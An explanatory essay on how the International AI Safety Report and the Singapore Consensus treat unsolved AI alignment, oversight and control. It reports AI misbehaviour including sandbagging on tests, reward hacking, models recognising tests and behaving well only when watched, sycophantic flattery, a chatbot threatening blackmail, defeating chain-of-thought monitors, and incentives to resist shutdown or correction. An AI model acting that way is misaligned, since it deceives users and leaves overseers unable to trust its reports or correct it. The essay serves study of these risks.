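# What the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus say about unsolved AI alignment

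## What are these documents, and what do they mean by alignment?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how to limit it. Governments started it in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs it. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is shorter and narrower, and lists technical research problems that AI scientists from a number of countries agree are worth working on. Each has had two editions, the Report in January 2025 and February 2026, and the Consensus in 2025 and July 2026. Both treat alignment, which roughly means getting an AI system to do what people intend, as an unsolved problem for highly capable systems.

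### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, the British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Government representatives attended, along with people from universities, companies and civil society. The countries there agreed to support a joint scientific report on advanced AI. Work on the report began shortly after the summit, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025).

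A provisional version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), appeared in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. It describes itself as only "a step towards" a shared understanding of the risks, and describes research on the subject as not yet settled science. Comments from scientists, companies, civil society groups and policymakers then shaped the full edition.

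That edition, the 2025 Report, came out in January 2025, ahead of a third summit in Paris. The 96 experts who contributed organized it around three questions: what this kind of AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist to address those risks. They considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Between that date and the report's release, OpenAI shared early results for a new model, o3, which did markedly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio wrote in a note at the front that he had thought one of these results was out of reach until recently, and that readers should take the risk assessments knowing that AI had gained capabilities since the experts finished writing.

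The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, subtitled *Capabilities and Risk Implications*, introduced a new kind of publication in October 2025. Bengio (2025) explained in it that a single yearly volume cannot keep pace with the field, where significant changes can come within months, sometimes weeks. The update covers training techniques that let AI systems reason step by step and work on their own for longer, and what these mean for biological risk, cyber security and oversight of the systems.

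The second full edition, the 2026 Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 before a summit in India. It has a narrower subject than the 2025 Report: "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 Report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the new edition leaves to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. The new edition still covers loss of control. The declaration that governments issued after Bletchley Park had already named issues of control among the frontier risks, and in both editions the section on loss of control contains the main discussion of misalignment.

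Neither edition recommends a policy, even where it finds that a safety technique is unreliable. The 2025 Report aims to be relevant to policy "but not in any way prescriptive". Both editions do describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which arises because AI capabilities can change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or, according to the 2026 Report, even harmful, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. The 2025 Report gives the example of students using general-purpose AI to cheat at school and university, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

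The dilemma is sharpest for loss of control. The International AI Safety Report says that if AI progress were extremely rapid and systems commonly hid their faults, waiting until the danger was clear might not leave time for the technical work needed to deal with it. It adds that preparation also has costs and that the danger may never materialise.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than a hundred people from 11 countries met in Singapore for the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. They included researchers from universities and AI companies, government officials and people from civil society. The meeting produced the *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), whose stated purpose is to identify research priorities in AI safety. The *Singapore Consensus* describes its contents as a synthesis of points on which a diverse group of researchers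 broadly agree.

The Consensus builds on the 2025 Report and on research agendas from AI companies, government institutes and academics. The Report reviews evidence across the whole range of risks from advanced AI, including effects on jobs, while the Consensus leaves out policy research and keeps to technical work that would make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The Consensus sorts that work into three areas. Risk assessment covers measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it meets the specification. Control covers monitoring and correcting a system after it has been built. The Consensus also says that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for AI to be safe overall.

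The Singapore Consensus argues that rivals should cooperate on safety research because some of it gives a company or country little competitive edge, while an accident anywhere damages everyone. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for customers but share information about aviation safety. The paper calls such research an area of mutual interest and includes certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations in it.

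A second meeting was held in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than a hundred participants from 13 countries. It led to the revised edition of July 2026, the 2026 Consensus. The revision makes societal resilience a fourth area, because incidents had increased despite efforts to prevent them. Societal resilience means preparing institutions and infrastructure for failures and misuse. A companion report covers how to manage AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight.

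The two series share people as well as material. Bengio, the Report's chair, sat on the committee that drafted the 2025 Consensus. Sören Mindermann was scientific lead of the 2025 Report and one of the coordinators who wrote up the Consensus a few months later. Stephen Casper helped write both. So where the texts agree about alignment, they are not fully independent sources.

### General-purpose AI, alignment and control

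All of these texts are about general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide range of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. This excludes narrow AI, such as a system that only ranks search results or plays chess. The definition covers more than chatbots. The 2025 Report includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because it has many distinct uses within its field. A system can also be general-purpose while being far less capable than artificial general intelligence, the usual name for a possible future AI that would equal or surpass people at all or almost all intellectual tasks. Several AI systems on the market in 2024 already counted as general-purpose.

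The Singapore Consensus also distinguishes a model from a system. The model is the trained mathematical core, such as GPT-4. The system is the product around it, such as the ChatGPT app, with its interface and filters. A developer can make a system safer without changing the model, for example by adding a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. Whether that counts as building a safer system or controlling an unsafe one depends on whether the filter is considered part of the system, and the Singapore Consensus acknowledges that its research areas overlap for this reason.

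To define alignment, the Report first distinguishes what an AI can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). The 2025 Report's glossary defines alignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions or values, and misalignment as its propensity to use them in ways that conflict with those intentions or values. Depending on the context, these may be the intentions and values of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole, so the same system could be aligned with its user and misaligned with everyone else. The 2026 glossary adds norms to the things a misaligned AI may conflict with.

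Both editions of the International AI Safety Report illustrate misalignment with an early version of one leading chatbot, which occasionally threatened its users and told one of them that it could blackmail and ruin him. The report calls the chatbot misaligned because it was using its language skills in a way that nobody had intended.

Tegmark and colleagues instead define alignment as the activity of creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. The definitions of control differ in the same way. The 2025 Report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways, while the Consensus defines it as the activity of monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. The difference matters little as long as readers notice which sense is meant. An alignment method (an activity) can succeed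 or fail at producing an aligned system (a property), and most of the argument about whether alignment is "solved" concerns the gap between applying such methods and achieving that property. Tegmark and colleagues don't claim that their definitions are better than anyone else's. The 2026 Consensus keeps both definitions.

Loss of control is a so far hypothetical scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the definition in their 2026 chapter on the subject to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, though their glossary keeps the older wording. A chatbot that insults a customer does not qualify, because its operator can still correct it or switch it off. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

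Loss of control can be passive or active. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too fast or too opaque to check, or they stop checking because they trust the result. In the active form, the systems themselves undermine control, for example by hiding what they are doing or by making it hard to shut them down. Both editions of the Report concentrate on the active form. The more common worry is that misalignment would cause it, but a person could also deliberately instruct a capable system to resist interference. A misaligned system would still need the capabilities to undermine human control, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity.

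An AI system can therefore be misaligned and still be under control. In an example from the 2025 Report, a dog scolded for jumping on the sofa learns to stay off it only while its owner is home. The Report uses this to illustrate how an AI system might learn to behave well only when observed. To extend the example, suppose the owner shuts the living-room door before going out. The dog is now under control because it can't reach the sofa, but it is still misaligned because it wants to jump on it.

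A neighbour's dog has lost all interest in sofas, so its owner leaves it alone all day with every door open and no camera running. That dog is aligned but unmonitored. Both owners come home to a clean sofa, but the first relies on the door and the second on having judged the dog correctly. If the second owner is wrong, nothing keeps the dog off the sofa. Like the first owner using a door, an AI company can restrict what a system may access, limit the actions it may take, and watch its output for signs of trouble. These measures can make a misaligned system safer to use for as long as they hold, but they don't change its propensities.

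### Why the emphasis falls on behaviour

The 2025 Consensus defines alignment in terms of behaviour, goals and values, but Tegmark and colleagues add in parentheses that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Work on misalignment is not limited to behaviour, however. Bengio and colleagues also list interpretability techniques, which researchers use to examine a model's internal components for signs of problems. Still, behaviour is much easier to observe than goals are.

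A goal, in the full sense of the word, is a stable aim that explains what a system does across many different situations, as wanting to get home explains a commuter's choice of street, train and detour. Developers train a general-purpose model by adjusting its internal numbers on a vast quantity of data, rather than by writing such an aim into its code. According to the 2025 Report, the resulting model's inner workings are largely inscrutable even to its developers, and there may be no single goal to find in them. Anyone can collect and score a model's answers and actions, so these are easier to train and test on than a goal.

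Judging a system by its behaviour is reasonable but limited. The International AI Safety Report describes existing risk evaluations as mainly spot checks, in which testers try a system in a set of specific situations. Good behaviour in those situations is evidence about similar ones. It is weaker evidence about situations no tester thought of, and weakest for a system that can tell when it is being tested, because such a system could behave well only during tests. Testers could detect this if they could inspect the system's inclinations directly, but no one can yet do that reliably with a general-purpose model.

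The Report's definition of misalignment is not entirely consistent. The main text of the 2026 chapter defines it by behaviour, as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with what people intend. The summary at the head of the same chapter describes misaligned systems as ones that "have goals" in conflict with those intentions. A year earlier, Bengio and colleagues had warned that some mathematical arguments for expecting dangerous behaviour depend on the notion of an AI system's goals, which is neither well understood nor directly observable in general-purpose models.

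Only the behavioural definition can be applied today. It was enough to classify the threatening chatbot as misaligned without settling whether the chatbot had goals or what they were. Goals become relevant again in the discussion of future systems, where the concern is that a system will keep pursuing something its developers did not intend, and will give false information or resist shutdown in order to continue. Calling alignment unsolved can therefore mean that developers cannot yet reliably produce the behaviour they intend. It can also mean that, even when a system's behaviour looks right, they cannot reliably tell whether it would stay right when unobserved.

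## What do the 2025 and 2026 Reports say about alignment methods?

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call alignment an open scientific problem, and say it is unclear whether current lines of research will be enough as AI systems grow more capable. In the 2025 Report, Bengio had reached much the same finding by going through the training methods that developers use, none of which reliably prevents unsafe behaviour. The main statements stand in these places:

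| Edition | Where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2025 | Executive summary | "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs" |
| Bengio, 2025 | 3.4.1, Training more trustworthy models | "researchers do not know how to specify abstract human preferences and values" |
| Bengio, 2025 | 3.4.1, key information | "no reliable methods to quantify the risk of unexpected model failures" |
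| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | 2.2.2, Loss of control | "AI alignment in general remains an open scientific problem" |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | 2.2.2, Loss of control | "unclear whether existing research directions aiming to target misalignment will suffice" |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | 3.1, Technical and institutional challenges | "Researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended" |
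| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | 3.3, Technical safeguards and monitoring | "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts" |

The 2025 Report included the finding in its executive summary. The 2026 Report's sentence about an open problem comes near the end of the chapter on loss of control, at the start of the passage on mitigation. Neither the executive summary nor the box of key points that opens the chapter repeats it. The 2026 summary does make a similar but more general point, that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood and safeguards have significant limitations.

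### The 2025 edition and its forerunner

The finding goes back to May 2024, when the provisional version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, opened its section on technical methods by stating that they were insufficient to prove that systems are safe. Methods could still improve and be useful without meeting that standard. Bengio found mixed results when he reviewed the next eight months. Researchers had learned more about what goes on inside models and had used it to defend them, but attackers had used the same kind of knowledge to break them and still had the advantage on balance. Evidence had also grown that a common way of training models can make their wrong answers more convincing.

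The 2025 edition discusses alignment in two sections. Section 2.2.3, on loss of control, explains how misalignment arises, and section 3.4.1 covers what developers do about it.

Much of what developers do to align models relies on human judgement. A new model first learns to imitate a vast quantity of text. Developers then fine-tune it, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more answers like those rated highly. Bengio says human feedback has substantially reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive answers. But a rater's approval is only a proxy for what the developer wants, and raters can approve of answers the developer doesn't want. Several widely used chatbots, for instance, sometimes match their stated views to the user's whether or not those views are true. Raters also lose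 concentration and miss errors in subjects they don't know.

Better raters would help with only part of the problem, because researchers cannot yet express aims such as reporting the truth, or working out what a user wants and doing it, in a form that training can use. Bengio adds that this may not be possible. The amount of human feedback is also tiny compared with the trillions of pieces of data used in the first stage of training, so it may not fully remove harmful knowledge the model learned in that stage.

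Machine unlearning is further training that aims to delete a specific harmful ability from a model, such as helping someone make explosives. In practice, it often suppresses the ability without removing it. A tester may then conclude that the model lacks an ability that a little extra training would restore.

Developers also use adversarial training. They write prompts designed to make the model misbehave, or have another AI system write them, and then train the model to handle those prompts properly. This helps to a limited extent. There are far too many possible prompts to search thoroughly, and in early 2025 it was generally easy to find a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training). Fixing weaknesses quickly once they are found may work better than trying to anticipate them. In one study, a system blocked more than 95% of attacks of a given kind after seeing a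 single example.

Jailbreaks are mostly a problem of misuse, since a person causes the failure deliberately. They matter for alignment because a model that refuses a request in English but grants it in Swahili has learned something narrower than its developers meant to teach. Bengio suggests that the cause may be goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong general lesson from its training. The same fault could appear when nobody is attacking the system.

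A more ambitious proposal is to design AI systems so that developers can prove them safe. Such a system would have a specification of acceptable outcomes, a world model that predicts what each action would cause, and a verifier that blocks any action whose predicted outcome breaks the specification. Suppose an AI system orders medicines for a hospital, and the specification requires that insulin never runs out. Before the system cancels a delivery, the world model predicts next week's stock, and the verifier blocks the cancellation if the stock could reach zero.

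A mathematical guarantee is attractive because it could hold in situations that no tester tried. But it would hold only as far as the world model was accurate, and a hospital's insulin stock is far easier to model than everything a general-purpose AI might affect. Bengio reports that nobody had yet demonstrated a practically useful guarantee for a general-purpose model. Existing systems might also need significant changes to their basic design before one was possible. He concludes that, until then, safety training has to concentrate on finding and fixing new failures before they cause unacceptable harm.

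Section 2.2.3 also considers whether alignment gets easier or harder as AI systems become more capable. One cause of misalignment is goal misspecification, where the objective or feedback that developers give a system differs from what they intend. Misspecification may become harder to avoid, because people find complex work harder to judge, and because more capable systems seem, at least in some settings, more likely to find behaviour that is rewarded by mistake. It may also become easier to avoid, because researchers are building AI tools that help people give feedback, and some experiments show that people work faster or more accurately with that help.

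The evidence on misgeneralisation is just as mixed. More feedback and a wider range of examples usually reduce it. But a highly capable system could learn to behave well only when someone is watching, which a simple system can't do. The International AI Safety Report leaves this question open and lists it among the research gaps.

### Why developers cannot guarantee the behaviour they want

Most of the reasons in the 2026 edition are in section 3.1, which is about the difficulty of managing AI risks in general. Bengio and colleagues describe gaps in what scientists know about training a model, explaining its output and testing it. These gaps make each other worse, because a developer could put up with imperfect training if she could look inside the finished model and see what had gone wrong, or if tests reliably showed it.

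Training pushes a model towards a mathematical objective that often captures only part of what the developer wants. A language model may learn to predict the next word in a text, while the company wants it to give people accurate and useful help. Predicting text well is good preparation for that, but it's a different task. Developers then add safety training to close the gap, but it may not extend to every kind of input, so they cannot always predict what a new model will do.

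Section 3.3 uses invented conversations to show how human feedback goes wrong. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku, and the model praises it without mentioning that it breaks the 5-7-5 syllable pattern. A user who enjoys the praise will probably rate the response highly. In another, someone asks whether to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. Only a rater with medical training could assess the answer, and even an experienced doctor would need time.

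People sometimes disagree about what a good answer is. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a family divided over euthanasia for a comatose uncle. Developers can make a model refuse such questions, follow the median opinion of some group of people, or adapt to each user. Researchers call the attempt to balance competing views pluralistic alignment. No version of it suits everyone equally, and some critics think it distracts from deeper problems such as the concentration of wealth and influence. Better engineering wouldn't settle the disagreement, because a company that could make its model behave exactly as it wanted would still have to decide how the model should behave.

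Researchers also can't yet solve the problem by looking inside the model. A general-purpose model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and represents information across many of them, so researchers often cannot trace how a particular question led to a particular answer. In mature safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical reliability standard before use, but Bengio and colleagues say computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a given harmful behaviour. This makes it harder to set testing standards and to decide who is liable when something goes wrong.

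Developers therefore depend heavily on tests, but results before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. Some tests don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, because a model can often use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question. Other tests miss important behaviour. When researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Testers also can't try every wording of a request. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

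Models also sometimes do worse on a test than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. So far they have observed it in experiments. If it became common, a reassuring result on a test of dangerous abilities would be much weaker evidence that a model lacks them.

Some of the obstacles are commercial. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Companies also keep much of what they know about their models private, including problems found during development, so outside scientists often can't check how well an alignment method worked on the most advanced systems.

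### The remedies on the 2026 list

Bengio and colleagues list remedies for misalignment in three short paragraphs of section 2.2.2. They say little there about how well these remedies work, and they discuss limits mostly in sections 3.1 and 3.3.

Varied training environments are a remedy for goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, an agent that had always found a coin in the same place learned to go to that place, and ignored the coin after researchers moved it. If the coin had moved around during training, the agent would have had to learn to follow it to get a reward. It is hard to know what to vary, because people use general-purpose models in situations that the developers never imagined. According to section 3.3, even a model that received a perfect training signal can fail in an unfamiliar context.

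Two other lines of work address the same problem. One is anomaly monitoring, or watching for behaviour that is unusual for the system. The other is trying to describe precisely what happens when an agent keeps its skills but applies them to the wrong goal, so that developers can design training and tests with this in mind.

Interpretability could help developers find problems inside a model before they appear in its behaviour. Researchers look for patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to ideas a person would recognise. Bengio's examples from 2025 range from specific people and places to errors in computer code. If researchers could find a pattern that reliably accompanied deception, developers could check for it during training or while people used the system. Bengio and colleagues say in section 3.3 that such internal monitors can be efficient but are not robust or reliable.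 Interpretability methods also depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

In 2025, Anthropic began examining models' internals for signs of situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues add that such methods are still uncommon, and that nobody has shown them to be competitive with other ways of evaluating models. Mathematical proofs of safety are at an even earlier stage. They assume that test conditions match conditions of use, and researchers can't yet apply them to large models. Experts disagree considerably about how useful either approach will eventually be.

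Scalable oversight uses other AI systems to help when the person rating an answer can't tell whether it is right, as in the warfarin question. In a version called debate, an AI system argues with itself over the correct answer, and a person uses the argument to decide. This should help if people find it easier to recognise a flaw that has been pointed out than to find it alone.

Researchers test these methods on tasks that the overseer could not do or check unaided. The 2025 Report says that debate had helped people find the right answers to hard questions. As a way of training models, it had succeeded only on a simple reading task, with mixed results on others such as mathematics problems. The 2026 Report still describes these methods as having limited reliability, and says the public doesn't know how much companies use them to train the most advanced models.

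An AI overseer might have the same faults as the system it oversees. Research on non-agentic AI tries to avoid this by separating the ability to predict from the tendency to act. For example, a non-agentic system could estimate how likely a command was to delete a company's customer records without having any task of its own to complete. Bengio and colleagues suggest that such systems could add a layer of oversight for agents that people don't trust, but they present this as a line of research and report no results. Meanwhile, companies are putting much of their effort into building agents. The list also mentions methods for keeping AI systems responsive to human oversight, a property many researchers call corrigibility, but doesn't explain how those methods work.

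Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI system reads these steps for signs of a harmful plan. Bengio and colleagues consider this an effective but unreliable way to spot flaws in how a model reasons.

Developers can also undermine the monitor by training the model to satisfy it. A model trained to write reasoning steps that look harmless may learn to do so and still misbehave. The monitor is therefore most informative when developers avoid this kind of training, but they then need another way to correct the behaviour it reveals.

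A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety cases on the 2026 list would be arguments that a model is unlikely to get around the measures that control it. Bengio and colleagues don't assess them separately, but the gaps in section 3.1 apply to them because they need evidence about how the model will behave, which neither inspection nor testing can yet provide reliably.

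AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks, nonetheless commonly call for a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The frameworks mostly cover dangers other than misalignment, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Of the twelve that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, only Google's lists misalignment as a risk, and only xAI's and Naver's list loss of control.

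Chain-of-thought monitoring and safety cases are part of AI control, and they are useful because alignment may have failed. Bengio and colleagues describe AI control as a young field that will have to cope with more capable systems that run for longer.

Section 3.3 also covers safeguards that are not on the list for loss of control. Developers can filter training data so that a model never learns something dangerous. This works better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, which limits its value for alignment. A developer can leave out papers on virology, but it's much harder to leave out everything from which a model might learn to mislead people. Sandboxing restricts what an agent can affect outside a closed environment. This limits the damage from a bad decision, but it also stops the agent from doing some of the work people want from it. Requiring a person to approve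 each action is often too slow, and people tend to trust automated systems more than they should.

Bengio and colleagues say that developers may need to use several safeguards at once because each has known weaknesses, an approach they call defence in depth. A company might combine safety training, filters on what users type and what the model produces, and a monitor. An attack or a fault then has to get past every layer, but the protection is much weaker if the same trick defeats them all.

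### What changed between the editions

The 2026 Report has a narrower scope than the 2025 Report. It still covers loss of control and misalignment but reorganizes the material around them. The 2025 section on loss of control referred readers to section 3.4.1 for remedies, which covered alignment alongside jailbreaks and invented facts. In 2026, loss of control has its own list of remedies. Section 3.3 now covers both training and monitoring, which had separate sections in 2025. The 2026 Report also drops the section on technical methods for privacy and adds one on societal resilience, which covers how to absorb the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

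The 2026 Report cuts the discussion of whether alignment gets easier or harder to a few sentences, which lean towards harder. It keeps the evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit their feedback, but its chapter on loss of control no longer mentions the evidence on the other side, such as the drop in offensive answers or the experiments in which AI helped people to give better feedback. The experts had probably not changed their minds about human feedback, since Section 3.3 still describes it as an effective way for models to learn good behaviour. But someone who reads only the chapter on loss of control gets a gloomier picture than in 2025.

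That chapter also drops the mathematical arguments that a capable system with the wrong goals would tend to evade its overseers. It gives more attention to where people deploy AI, especially how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it is allowed to do. A power company can keep a misaligned model away from its control room without knowing how to align it. But Bengio and colleagues warn that competition may push companies to relax such restrictions when they are costly.

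The most important new evidence concerns testing. The January 2025 Report said that systems that behave well only under observation might become possible, but that there was little evidence on how likely this was. The 2026 Report says that models regularly recognise test prompts as tests. Models have also become better at finding loopholes that earn a high score without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. The Report lists the growing difficulty of testing models before release among the year's key developments. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but developers can no longer assume that the model treats a test like ordinary use.

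The First Key Update, published in October 2025, raised part of this problem when it said that advances in capability create new challenges for overseeing AI systems. The Second Key Update, published in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The 2026 Report says that jailbreaks and similar attacks had become harder to carry out. In some of these attacks, the attacker hides instructions in material that the AI system reads, and figures from AI developers show that this type succeeded less often against newer models. Its success rate was still fairly high, and users could sometimes get a harmful answer by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

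## What does the Singapore Consensus list as unsolved?

*The Singapore Consensus* has no separate chapter on alignment. Most of the topic is in the chapter on development, because engineers have to specify how a system should behave and later verify that it does. The hardest cases are in the chapter on control, in a section titled "AGI and ASI control problem". ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at any kind of intellectual work.

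Risk assessment matters for alignment too, because developers who can't measure misalignment can't tell whether they have reduced it. Researchers who test a model's values can get very different results by changing simple features of the test. One system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, and nobody discovered this until after its release. Tegmark and colleagues conclude that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour.

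### Stating what a system should do

A specification can fail because a system follows it too literally. Suppose a clinic asks an AI system to reduce missed appointments. The system could send patients reminders, or it could stop offering appointments to the people who miss them most. Either would satisfy the instruction as written. Tegmark and colleagues compare the problem to the legend of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. A system may also tamper with the process that scores it, and then even a well-written objective gives little protection. Researchers have seen early examples of such tampering in language models.

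One response is to stop treating the instruction as the whole goal. In an assistance game, a system starts uncertain about what its user wants and learns it as it goes. The clinic's system might then ask before turning anyone away.

This helps only if the user's wishes are clear enough to learn. People's preferences change, depend on context and sometimes contradict each other, so Tegmark and colleagues consider it fundamentally difficult to align a system with even one person. Someone might ask an assistant in the morning to block social media until six, then ask it at noon to lift the block. Both requests are sincere, and the assistant has to decide which to follow. The 2026 edition adds that preferences can be incomplete or malleable. If so, there may be no settled wish for a system to discover, and a system meant to satisfy its user could succeed by changing the user's preferences to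 ones that are easier to satisfy.

Developers also struggle to define the limits of acceptable behaviour. The same laboratory protocol can help a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to make a weapon. A user can divide a harmful task into steps that look harmless individually, and a rule applied to each request separately would allow every step.

The only problem Tegmark and colleagues call "fundamentally unsolvable" is that people disagree about how AI systems should behave. They suggest looking for procedures that people accept even when they dislike the result, as many do with voting. A vote can decide what a system does even if people still disagree about who is right, but it doesn't always produce a clear winner.

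For example, three members of a school board might be choosing what an AI tutor should do when a pupil asks for the answer to an exercise:

| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Give a hint | Show a full solution | Refuse |
| Ben | Show a full solution | Refuse | Give a hint |
| Carla | Refuse | Give a hint | Show a full solution |

Anna and Carla prefer a hint to a full solution. Anna and Ben prefer a full solution to a refusal, and Ben and Carla prefer a refusal to a hint. Whatever the tutor does, two of the three would rather it did something else. A more obedient tutor wouldn't help, because the board has no majority view for it to obey.

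The word "unsolvable" therefore applies to disagreement between people, not to alignment in general. Developers might still be able to make an AI system follow a rule once people had agreed on how to choose one.

### Showing that the system does it

Tegmark and colleagues hope that mathematical proofs of safety, which the 2025 Report also discusses, could one day provide the kind of numerical assurances about AI that engineers expect for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Like that report, they say nobody can yet use such methods to give strong assurances about the most advanced systems.

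This is difficult partly because a proof requires an exact statement. "This program never writes to that folder" is exact enough to prove, but "This assistant is honest" isn't, because it's unclear what honesty means for a model. Tegmark and colleagues call a model dishonest when it states something that it internally assesses as false. Researchers can sometimes find signs of that assessment inside the model, but when they can't, they have no way to apply the definition, so they can't prove that the model is honest.

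A proof also needs something that a mathematician can analyse. One possible approach is to extract a method that a model has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is much easier to verify. This would work for only some of what a model can do. A physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but she can't write down how she recognises her mother. A developer who used only the verified code would have a safer but less capable system.

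Proofs about smaller parts are more realistic. Engineers could try to verify the code that an AI system writes, the software that connects it to other tools, or the barriers that contain it. They could then build larger systems from verified components. A proof that a barrier's software has no gaps would still not cover what a person might do after reading the model's advice.

Ordinary testing can't easily supply the missing numbers. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and the tests represent how people will use it, a statistician can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail on up to 100,000 of them. To show with the same confidence that it would fail less than once a day, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

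Even then, the tests would have to represent real use, and attackers don't choose their requests at random. The 2026 edition mentions a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. It also notes that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower limit on how badly a model can behave.

### Overseeing a more capable system

If developers can't prove that a system will behave well, they need to supervise it, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable than its supervisors. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, and *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on one of the obstacles to such oversight, lists several other methods. In self-critique, a model points out flaws in answers so that a person can judge them better. In recursive reward modelling, people train a model to predict human preferences, and its feedback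 helps to train a more capable model, which can help to train the next one. Researchers also study whether a strong model that learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect answers can outperform the supervisor.

These methods are more promising where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can check that 83 times 97 is 8,051. A serious flaw in a plan for rebuilding a country's power grid, however, might be as hard to spot as the plan was to write. Debate won't help if the person can't follow an explanation of the flaw, or if both sides miss it. Tegmark and colleagues say that debate and similar methods "might not scale to superhuman systems".

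In nested oversight, people oversee a slightly more capable model and, once they trust it, use it to oversee the next, so a weaker system doesn't have to supervise a much stronger one directly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025), which Consensus coordinator Tegmark co-authored, studies how often this would work. It uses Elo ratings, the measure of playing strength in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten of every eleven points.

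With a 400-point gap between the overseer and the system it oversaw, nested oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, but only 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding hidden opponents), 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These are theoretical estimates based on games, so they don't measure how well a company could oversee a real model. But they suggest that success depends heavily on the task, and that a good result in debate is little reason to expect oversight to find sabotage in code.

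A short calculation shows why long chains of overseers are fragile. The numbers are invented. If each step has a 90% chance of working, given that every earlier step has worked, the chance that five steps all work is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59%. Other values give these results:

| Chance that each step works | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
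| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Using fewer steps can lower the chance of success, because each step then has to bridge a bigger gap. If a single large step had a 40% chance of working, five smaller steps at 90% each would raise the overall chance to 59%. Ten even smaller steps at 94% each would lower it to 54%. Engels calculates the number of steps that gives the best chance of success and identifies conditions under which nested oversight works.

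A chain of overseers is also very different from defence in depth, because every step in the chain has to work. When five monitors watch the same system, it may be enough for one of them to notice a problem. If each monitor misses 10% of problems and their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss only one problem in 100,000. Their mistakes will probably be related, especially if developers built the monitors from similar models. Still, a company that uses AI to supervise AI should know which arrangement it has, because it may not notice when a step in a chain fails, and may go on to trust a model that it shouldn't.

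### Why a system might resist correction

A corrigible system lets an authorised person change its goals or shut it down. Some obstacles are practical. A system may run on many computers at once, and nobody should switch off a self-driving car on a motorway until something else has taken over the driving. Tegmark and colleagues also describe a more theoretical obstacle. It's hard to ensure that an agent with a goal has no incentive to interfere with such a change or shutdown.

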